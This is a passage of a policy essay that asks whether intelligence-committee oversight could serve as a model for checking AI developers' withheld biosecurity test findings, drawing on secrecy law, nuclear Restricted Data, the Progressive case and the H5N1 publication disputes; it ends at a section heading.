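# Intelligence oversight as a model for checking secret AI biosecurity findings: where the comparison fails and what still transfers

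## Why intelligence oversight is proposed for withheld AI biology findings

Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test new models for signs that they could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish their conclusions and some of the results but hold back others, often arguing that the details would help people trying to make such weapons. A withheld finding is a result about a model's biological capability or its safeguards that its holder describes or relies on but does not publish in full.

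Long before AI, intelligence agencies were making claims about foreign threats without being able to show the public why they believed them. In the United States, two committees of Congress read the secret material on the public's behalf. One proposal would copy that arrangement for AI biology. A small group would see the withheld findings and give an attestation, a public statement about what the secret evidence supports.

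### What the findings are and who holds them

The most common finding is a benchmark score. The developer gives the model a fixed set of questions and a program marks the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the collection of test results published with Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, reports that the model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, and that human experts averaged 0.221.

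In an uplift trial, some people do a task with the model and others do it without, and uplift is how much better the first group does. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan something catastrophic with the model's help, then grade how useful it was. A safeguard failure is a failure of the protections around a model, and it can come to light long after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported one that lasted 11 months. The 133 million figure measures how much traffic went unfiltered and doesn't show whether anyone misused the gap.

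Benchmarks are also the easiest of these tests for an outsider to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that they make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that developers publish too little about the other kinds of test for a reader to tell what the measured performance corresponds to.

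The developer holds nearly all of this material. Contractors hold some of it. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied and graded two of the Mythos 5.1 tests. The federal government has some findings of its own, because five developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. The Next Web reported that this access was voluntary and that CAISI had no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff.

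The usual reason for withholding AI biology findings is information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. It can apply to test methods as well as results. In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, warned that publishing its methods in full could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as another reason, with computing and training information as the examples. Some test material also stays private to keep the test valid. Dyno's sequences are unpublished, which gives Anthropic confidence that the answers were not in the model's training data. A reader who sees only that something is missing can't tell which reason applies.

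### The Mythos 5.1 decision

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk by two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. In practice, the test is whether a well-resourced team with the model could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model and concluded, "with some uncertainty", that it does not reach CB-2.

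The automated tests do little to support that conclusion. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable capability. On an RNA design problem that Dyno had given to 57 people from the top of the American job market, it matched the best of them. It fell well short on a DNA-screening test, which Anthropic plans to retire because it doubts that the scores reflect real biology.

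The decision therefore rests on human judgment. Biology experts rated the model's uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the score reserved for the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that it offered few new ideas, was too willing to follow a weak plan, and tended to make mistakes that only a specialist would catch. In one exercise, however, teams of biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

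Outside readers who worked through the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they were bothered by how much they had to take on trust. Fewer than ten experts may have supplied the ratings, with only three for chemistry. The RNA test may have understated the model's abilities, because the readers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times its resources. Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological judgment, although METR had tested the same model on automating AI research. At a minimum, the readers wanted a third party to see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. They pointed to a review by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, of a recent Anthropic Risk Report.

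Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment published in August with some passages redacted, raises a similar difficulty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from management, had the authority to request an external review but had not used it. In its report, Anthropic also reworded the novel-weapons threshold. thezvi thought it reasonable to treat AI substituting for scarce experts as the main scenario, but worried about looking only at that path. A checker who accepted the wording and examined only the data would miss this problem.

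Anthropic has since moved towards outside checking. In October it announced that a METR team would have access comparable to an employee's, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators.

### The committees and the four features

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House followed with a Permanent Select Committee in 1977. Both came out of investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies, including spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders. The committees oversee the CIA, the National Security Agency and the rest of the intelligence community, mostly behind closed doors. They write the bills that authorize the agencies' spending, and the agencies must by law keep the committees "fully and currently informed".

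Members of the congressional intelligence committees see secret material because voters elected them and their chamber put them on the committee. No agency vets them first, though their staff need clearances. On the Senate committee, the majority party has only one more seat than the minority, and the vice chairman comes from the minority. The House committee gives the majority a wider margin. Each chamber also has a procedure for releasing classified information over the President's objection, which can end in a vote of the whole chamber.

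Four features of this design might carry over to AI. Statutory access is a standing legal right to receive information without asking for each item. Clearance is a government decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information. Bipartisan membership means that political rivals see the same evidence. Publication authority is the power to decide what becomes public, even if whoever holds the secret objects.

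AI developers and their outside reviewers already negotiate over who controls publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work for METR, and that it made no redactions. That review covered models acting against their developers' intentions, not biology. Under a newer arrangement, METR's six embedded evaluators can publish without a company veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to both sets of terms without any statute requiring it to.

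### The case for the comparison

Citizens cannot read the intercepts behind an intelligence claim, but they can watch people who have read them, some of whom would gain by exposing a false claim. When a chairman from one party and a vice chairman from the other both sign a statement about what the evidence supports, that statement is more credible than the agency's own, because at least one of them had a motive to refuse. This works without publishing the intercepts or assuming that either politician is especially honest, as long as their interests conflict and both have seen the same evidence.

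The Mythos 5.1 decision seems to fit this pattern well. The important evidence is a modest number of expert judgments, with transcripts that might be unsafe to publish. A committee with full access could read them and announce whether they support Anthropic's conclusion or only a weaker one, without releasing any protocols. A developer that expected this review would have reason to write more carefully.

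Developers accept much of the premise. Anthropic says it brings in evaluators because it cannot share everything publicly and wants others to see the material and report reasoned conclusions. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* goes further, arguing that decisions about frontier AI risk belong to representative government, not to companies acting alone. But no public institution yet has that role. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes outside testing in which access varies by developer, companies often set the scope, and nothing obliges them to act on the results; it is still undecided who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Congress has so far passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). One bill, the AI Incident Reporting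 Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*, but this would not give Congress a right to read the evidence behind a release decision.

Three objections stand against the comparison:

- Classification, the government's legal system for restricting information that could damage national security, guards the sources and methods by which agencies collect intelligence, while in biology the hazard lies in the content itself.
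- Intelligence agencies answer to Congress by law and depend on it for money, while developers are private firms that Congress cannot compel in the same way.
- A developer has sales, investors and rivals to think about when it decides what to withhold, and overseers who learned their trade on government agencies may not recognize those motives.

### Claims of danger and claims of safety

An overseer's task also depends on which claim it has to confirm. One good example is enough to confirm that a danger exists, such as a transcript in which the model led a novice to a plan that specialists judge workable. To confirm that the danger does not exist, the overseer has to judge whether the testers asked the right questions, gave the model enough time and computing power, and used experts good enough to recognize success. The overseer can't fully settle this from the file, because the testers may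 not have run the test that would have revealed the danger.

Mythos 5.1 needed the harder kind of attestation. Its red-teamers generally used an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses its assessment relied on are somewhat more pronounced in that version, but it also sees them in the released model, and it lowered its confidence only modestly. A committee that read every transcript would still have to decide whether that adjustment was large enough, which takes technical skill as well as access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels" to show what a given audit can and cannot conclude, and a public attestation of safety would need a similar label.

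Developers often make both kinds of claim about one model. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, and also that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. A developer can also make a weaker claim, that it can no longer rule out a danger. Anthropic gave that reason for switching on stronger protections with Claude Opus 4. An attester who shortened this claim to "the model is dangerous" would be reporting a finding that Anthropic had not made.

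Claims of danger can be hard to verify and risky to announce. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The Congressional Research Service added that the company did not assert that these people intended harm. An overseer with the logs could confirm what they asked the model to do, but would know little more than Anthropic about why. Announcing a danger can also create an attention hazard, the risk of pointing people towards a dangerous possibility even when the details stay secret. Announcing that nothing was found mostly avoids this risk, which gives a cautious committee a reason to report findings of safety but not findings of danger.

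### What the evidence can show

Secrecy statutes and orders show what the government may lawfully restrict, and from whom. Past disputes over publishing dangerous biology research show how scientists and officials behaved, though there have been only a few. Published AI tests show what a model did under stated conditions and, on close reading, what the developer left out. The law on congressional powers and government access determines how much an overseer could demand, though it might get less. Company reports are most useful where an outside reviewer saw the unpublished version, because a reader can then compare the company's claim with the reviewer's verdict. The intelligence committees' history is the only direct test of the four features in practice. It covers half a century, and part of it is still classified.

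## What secrecy law protects, in intelligence and in biology

American secrecy law only partly supports the objection that intelligence agencies keep secrets to protect their sources, while in biology the content itself is the hazard. The law also protects content for its own sake, including information about nuclear weapons that a private person produced without government help.

### What officials may classify

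Presidents, not Congress, write most of the rules on government secrets. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The order in force is President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from the National Archives, was still applying it in August 2026, as ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) shows.

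Under the order, an official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has authority to make original classification decisions.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into at least one of the eight categories in section 1.4.
- Unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

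Intelligence sources and methods share one of the order's eight categories with intelligence activities and codes. The other seven are military plans and weapons, information from foreign governments, foreign relations, scientific or economic matters relating to national security, programs for safeguarding nuclear material, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The order uses a surveillance statute's definition of those weapons, which includes biological agents and toxins. Much of the list therefore concerns content, including information about biological weapons.

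The time limits on secrecy also treat human sources and weapon designs alike. Most classified information must become public within 25 years unless officials grant an exemption. When officials first classify something, the order lets them exceed that limit for information that would clearly reveal a human source and for "key design concepts" of weapons of mass destruction.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security." This protects most biology, but an experiment that showed how to defeat a vaccine might well be clearly related. The bar would then not apply, and whether officials could classify the experiment would depend on the other four conditions.

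### Removing the source and keeping the conclusion

Congress also protected intelligence sources and methods in the National Security Act of 1947, which made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for preventing their unauthorized disclosure. The Director of National Intelligence now has that duty. It guards mostly against future harm. If a foreign government identifies an informant or learns that someone is reading its messages, the agency loses the intelligence it would have gathered from then on, and the informant may be imprisoned or killed.

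Suppose an intelligence file contains this invented sentence: "A chemist at the Tarsk plant told our officer on 3 May that the plant began making nerve agent in March." The agency could publish a shorter one: "We judge with high confidence that the Tarsk plant is making nerve agent." This version leaves out the chemist, the officer, the meeting and the starting month, which perhaps only a few employees knew. The public still learns the important part, and outsiders can look for confirmation in satellite pictures or ask for an inspection. The White House order encourages this kind of editing by requiring officials, whenever practicable, to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum or prepare an unclassified version.

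This doesn't always work. If only four people knew the plant was running, even the bare conclusion would point to the chemist. But usually something useful is left to release.

An invented finding from an AI test might read, "On 3 May a novice using the model got past the step where most attempts fail, by changing one condition," with the original naming the step and the condition. The editor has to remove both, which are the content, because removing the date, the novice and the laboratory would not reduce the hazard. The published version might be "The model helped a novice past a difficult step," which is still worth knowing. But an outsider has no equivalent of the Tarsk plant to look at, so they have to rely much more on whoever read the original.

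So the objection is right about which details must be withheld. It goes too far if it implies that nothing can be released, because a verdict on a model is different from the laboratory details that support it. Some withheld AI material also resembles an intelligence method. Private test questions, for example, stay useful only while no model has trained on them, and an overseer used to protecting an agency's future access to information would easily understand that reason for secrecy.

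### Nuclear secrets in private hands

Nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy law, which creates a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category when officials declassify it.

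Quist's *Security Classification of Information* identifies two features that set Restricted Data apart from other secrets. First, it is "born classified," meaning that the law applies from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it. Second, the government doesn't have to own it. A physicist working alone could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it because he or she lacks a clearance. The law allows the physicist to have the idea but not to communicate it to anyone without authorization.

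Congress made the category this broad partly because it found technical information hard to separate from basic nuclear science. The first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have restricted the former and left basic science free, but the final Act controlled nearly everything. Anyone drafting a biological version would face the same difficulty.

Nuclear secrecy, however, began with scientists withholding their own findings. In early 1940, before the United States entered the war, Leo Szilard and other physicists began holding back papers on fission. The government's uranium committee wasn't interested in controls, and an admiral at one meeting suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists tested graphite too, but got the wrong result and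 turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

By June 1940, physicists had a review committee. It sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them eventually under their original dates, so that authors kept the credit. AI developers are now at a similar stage with biology, except that each mostly decides for itself what to hold back.

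Even after 1946, the government usually got what it wanted by asking. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges after a similar request. Under regulations from 1998, the law applies a little less automatically to private work. Such work counts as Restricted Data only after the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally determines in writing that it does. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

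### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine said it would publish the article anyway, and the government sued.

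The main record of the argument is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The defendants said that their article on the hydrogen bomb contained only data already in the public domain. The government answered that facts from public sources could still become secret when someone combined them. Judge Robert Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public record. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation develop one faster by providing a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys."

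This is close to what AI developers now call uplift. Warren considered how much time the article would save a country that already had some ability, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. A model that assembles a workable plan from scattered papers raises the same problem. The executive order likewise lets officials classify a compilation of the government's own unclassified information if the combination reveals something the separate items do not.

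Warren stopped publication with a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind in American history. He cited a "disparity of risk," reasoning that the wrongful silencing of a magazine could be put right later but a nuclear war could not. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren wrote that the most vital difference between the two cases was that a specific statute covered the hydrogen bomb article. Biology has no such statute. Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without one, but that is one trial judge's view in a case that never reached a final ruling.

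Before issuing the injunction, Warren had offered the two sides mediation. Five mediators with clearances would have ten days to settle what to delete. Two would be senior weapons scientists, two would come from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge would chair. The parties had a few hours to accept, and he would issue the injunction unless both agreed. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested that they settle out of court, warning that similar cases could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. Like the proposed attesters for AI biology, Warren's mediators would have been cleared outsiders with differing interests. But their job was to negotiate a text, and there was no plan for them to tell the public what the evidence supported.

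Warren also considered appointing neutral experts to advise him but decided they would only add to the opinions on each side. He had read affidavits from many distinguished scientists who understood the material and still disagreed about the danger. An oversight committee with full access may also end up divided.

Other publications printed essentially the same information as the *Progressive* article, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Quist describes the case as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who would not comply.

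### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress had a committee for secrets of this kind thirty years before the Senate set up its intelligence committee. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and its purposes included an administrative system that would keep Congress "currently informed." The committee had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party.

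The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes an unusually strong body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee could act on legislation, had exclusive access to the information behind its secret deliberations, and had a statutory right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of everything the Atomic Energy Commission did. Intelligence agencies now have a duty to keep their own committees "fully and currently informed", but the report says the joint committee used its right so vigorously that there is arguably no equivalent today. The U.S. Code shows that the 1954 Act also contained a section on classifying information that originated in the committee itself.

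The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2010) notes that people looking for a better way to oversee intelligence have often pointed to this committee. It fits biology better than the intelligence committees do, at least in the kind of secrets it handled. Its members dealt with weapon designs and production methods, which would not have been safe to publish even with an informant's name removed. Congress oversaw content secrets like these for three decades, so the objection about content can't rule out legislative oversight.

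The comparison is weaker when it comes to obtaining information. The commission, which had a duty to inform the joint committee, was a government agency at the center of the whole field. When the 1954 Act opened nuclear power to industry, companies obtained Restricted Data through permits from the commission, and their employees needed clearances. The commission therefore had leverage over the companies, as the committee did over the commission. AI developers need no such permit to train or test a model. CAISI depends on their agreement, so even if it told a new committee everything it knew, most withheld findings could still be missing.

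The joint committee's reputation is also disputed. In 2004, after the September 11 commission had revived interest in the model, a senior Senate Republican aide told Roll Call that the committee "wasn't really that effective" and that nobody wants to serve on joint committees (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004). This is a single anonymous remark from someone whose chamber stood to lose authority to a joint panel. It conflicts with the researchers' account less than it seems to, since a committee can be very good at extracting information and still achieve little with it.

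In 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee and, in the same law, required the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the ordinary committees with jurisdiction over them "fully and currently informed." The right to information continued without the joint committee, which suggests that an AI version of that right would not need a special committee either.

### Why biology has no such category

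Federal policy on university science has favored openness. The main statement of that policy is still National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 and whose text appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*. Under the directive, fundamental research is to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Where national security requires control of federally funded work, the agency should use classification, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

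Directive 189 fits a developer's tests badly. It concerns government-funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. A company testing its own unreleased model is closer to proprietary research. The directive neither protects that company if it wants to publish nor gives officials power to stop it.

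Biologists had mostly regulated themselves, starting with safety rules for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. After the attacks of 2001, President George W. Bush gave the power to classify information as Secret to the Secretary of Health and Human Services in December 2001 and to the Secretary of Agriculture in September 2002. A health official with a dangerous result no longer had to ask another department to classify it. The change did not expand what the government could classify, and it still could not classify an independent laboratory's results. In the later dispute over H5N1 bird flu papers, federal advisers recommended that the journals remove some material, and nobody classified the research.

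In *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy* (2006), Gorman argued for going further. He said that the money, knowledge and materials needed for a biological attack were becoming accessible faster than those for other weapons of mass destruction. Basic equipment was already common in schools and clinics. Governments had restricted access to the most dangerous pathogens with little complaint from scientists, and he thought restricting dangerous information was a logical next step. He proposed a fairly modest change to the export rules, under which the government would be notified of American research on listed pathogens and toxins and could vet it for security risks.

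Gorman also reports scientists' objections to such controls. They worried that the government already classified too much, and they pointed out that science and scientists' careers advance through open publication. The microbiologist Ronald Atlas compared government regulation of sensitive research to "a license to think." Research is also international, so an American rule might only move publication abroad. The Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether classification would work in fields with no history of it, or whether scientists in those fields would accept it.

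Both sides argue from the fact that the equipment is cheap and widespread. If an attacker can easily get the equipment, know-how makes up more of what he still lacks, so keeping it from him matters more. But cheap equipment also means a great many legitimate laboratories, and they need much of the same knowledge to make vaccines and diagnose disease. Few people outside weapons programs, by contrast, need to know how a hydrogen bomb works. A biological category as broad as Restricted Data would probably do a lot of damage to medicine. A narrow one would do less, but Congress would have to publish a definition precise enough for laboratories to follow, and attackers could use that definition to work out where to look.

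Nuclear law has a narrower model that may be more useful. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to protect the security plans of commercial reactors but could not classify them, because they belonged to private operators and did not concern a government program. In 1980 Congress gave it a separate power over Safeguards Information. As Quist recounts, the commission could restrict unclassified security details if disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to have a significant adverse effect by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Congress had also considered "could have," which might have let officials withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm, and "is likely to," which would have required better than even odds.

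For AI biology, a law like this would suit failures in a model's protections better than the biology itself. A known way around a biological filter is much like a hole in a reactor's fence. It endangers the public until someone repairs it, and restricting information about it hinders science very little. However, the reactor operators held federal licenses, which gave the commission a ready way to enforce the rule.

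### When a developer's finding can be classified

If a developer tests its own model with its own staff and money and no government involvement, the White House order does not let officials classify the findings. Even if a finding concerns weapons of mass destruction and its release might do describable damage to national security, it fails the ownership condition. Export rules may limit what technical information the company can send abroad, but the classification system does not require the company to keep the finding secret.

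The answer changes when the government does the testing. If CAISI runs the test, or an agency pays a contractor to run it, the result is information produced by or for the government. An official with the right authority may then classify it if the other conditions hold, even though a private company owns the model. Some results may be secret from the start, because Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

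It is less clear whether the government can classify findings that a developer produces and then shares. If a company gives CAISI a copy of its own red-teaming transcripts, the government holds the copy, but it is arguable whether the information is "under the control" of the government, and the order does not define control. Officials would have a stronger case for classifying their own analysis of the transcripts. Even if they classified the copy, this would probably not stop the company from publishing its original.

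If a government contractor, licensee or grantee produces information that it believes needs classifying, it must protect the information and promptly send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A developer with a defense contract might have this duty for work under that contract, but the contract would not bring the rest of its research under government ownership or control. Even for contract work, the procedure doesn't require a developer to send findings that it doesn't believe need classifying.

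Secrecy law treats nuclear findings differently from biological ones. If a model under test produced a bomb design that officials had never declassified, the transcript could be Restricted Data even if a private company had funded all the work. Classification law would leave the same testers free to publish an equally dangerous biology transcript.

For most withheld findings, then, a clearance has no legal effect. A developer could require overseers to hold clearances as evidence that someone had vetted them, but the duty to keep the findings confidential would have to come from a contract, a committee's own rules or a new statute. Classifying the findings would protect them, but it would also bar outside reviewers without clearances, who now do most of the independent checking, from reading them.

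The order imposes some rules on officials that developers do not face. An official who classifies a document must be identifiable, cite the category that applies, set a date or event for release, and mark which portions are secret. Officials may not classify anything to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and people with authorized access can challenge a decision. Classification law does not require a developer to explain a redaction in a safety report or say when the redaction will end.

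Officials do not always follow these rules. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026 at the panel that gives final rulings on declassification, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. The Knight First Amendment Institute calls overclassification rampant, but nobody knows exactly how common it is. The last government-wide figures are for 2017, when officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify and about 49 million derivative ones, which cover new documents that reuse classified information. ISOO then stopped reporting totals because the agencies' data was too poor to use.

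Informal pressure doesn't show up in the legal texts either. The nuclear statute was sweeping, but on most of the occasions Quist describes, the government simply asked a magazine or company to stop, and it did. Officials who cannot classify a developer's biology finding can still ask the developer not to publish it. A company that already wants to keep the finding secret has little reason to refuse.

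## Past disputes over publishing dangerous biology

Since 2001, officials worried about a biology paper have usually had to persuade its authors or the journal, because classification was unavailable or impractical. A few of these disputes are documented well enough to show what people did when the content itself was dangerous, and how well outsiders could check the claims.

### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a genetically modified mousepox virus had killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox doesn't endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that a similar change could let smallpox escape its vaccine.

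*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the disagreement that followed. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another laboratory might make a similar change without realizing what could result. Critics thought publication only created a danger. Another group at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Some experts thought publication had helped by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompting work on smallpox drugs.

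The people deciding whether to publish also lacked some relevant facts. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, pointed out that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors could see classified information about smallpox proliferation. AI developers are in a similar position, since they have the test results but governments hold most of the intelligence about who is trying to build biological weapons. An overseer cleared to read that intelligence might judge some findings better than the developer could.

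### The first vote on H5N1

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The true death rate may be lower, since people who never see a doctor aren't counted. Before 2011 nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. Two teams funded by the US government then showed that modified versions could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

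The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which it had set up in 2005 to advise on research that others could misuse. The members held Secret clearances, according to Holtcamp, and they read the manuscripts and talked to both lead authors. In late 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work.

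The board wanted to publish the warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals but withhold the details of how the laboratories had done it. Health officials could use the warning without those details. This plan resembled an intelligence agency's practice of publishing a judgment and removing the informant's name. But hardly anyone outside an agency needs that name, whereas scientists who track bird flu had a good reason to want the mutations, because they could look for the same changes in viruses from poultry and wild birds.

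Both journals agreed to redact, although no law required them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused this kind of work for 60 days and later extended the pause.

### Why the board changed its advice

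In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened scientists and health officials in Geneva. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The 22 participants, from 11 countries, called for full publication. The authors then revised their papers. The US government reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March for a closed session that included a classified briefing and new, unpublished information about the virus in the field.

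NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision. The six dissenters thought none of these should be communicated.

The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier had made. The majority thought the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce viruses that were both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did spread that way and appeared to be as harmful as his starting strain, so they judged that his paper could help someone misuse the work in the near term. They were less worried by Kawaoka's paper, which used less virulent strains.

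They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to improve surveillance and help officials choose vaccine strains. It also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. It added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

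All 18 voters had access to the same papers and briefings. A committee reviewing withheld AI findings could split in the same way, over what an experiment showed, before it discussed what to publish. The board handled its split rather well. Its public report included the vote and both sides' reasons but not the mutations, so an outsider could learn which factual question divided the experts. The report is about as close as these disputes come to the attestation proposed for AI, and it was more informative than a bare statement that the board favored publication.

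It is less clear how far the evidence explains the reversal. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that redaction had failed partly because there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to do it. The board's report makes the scientific case for publication and separately calls for a system of controlled access. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reported that another member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) about the process behind the new advice. He had voted to publish one of the papers. So the majority may have advised publication both because they now thought the danger was lower and because they had no workable alternative, and the vote alone can't show how much each reason mattered.

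### Nowhere to send the details

Several rules made a compromise difficult. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that Directive 189 left no option between open publication and classification. Classification was impractical for H5N1 because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* reports that the NIH director, Francis Collins, told board members, on legal advice, that they had no authority to impose a redaction.

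An agency that agreed to hold the missing details might have had to release them. The National Academies explain that the public can request unclassified information held by the federal government, even if the government doesn't own it, unless an exemption applies.

Export law also complicated redaction. It exempts fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but those who accept limits on publication can lose the exemption. Sending the redacted part to a foreign scientist might then require a license. This was a serious drawback for H5N1, because many of the people who most needed the data worked in countries where the virus was circulating.

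Even without these laws, somebody would have had to run the system. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later asked who would hold the data, who would decide which scientists could see it, and how a university could keep it confidential. In 2012 his journal adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers.

NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the board's new advice on 20 April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's after revision. The board's role shrank after the dispute, as its April 2012 charter dropped its general remit to review specific experiments. In 2016 the board wrote that efforts to restrict unclassified information to those who needed it had been "to date unsuccessful" (quoted in Evans, Selgelid and Simpson,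 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*).

A committee that only told the public whether a developer's evidence supported its claims would avoid much of this trouble, because it wouldn't have to distribute the evidence. But some withheld findings would be useful to vaccine makers, or to companies that check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The committee's public statement wouldn't include those findings, so these groups would need a separate channel to receive them.

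### Botulinum toxin "type H"

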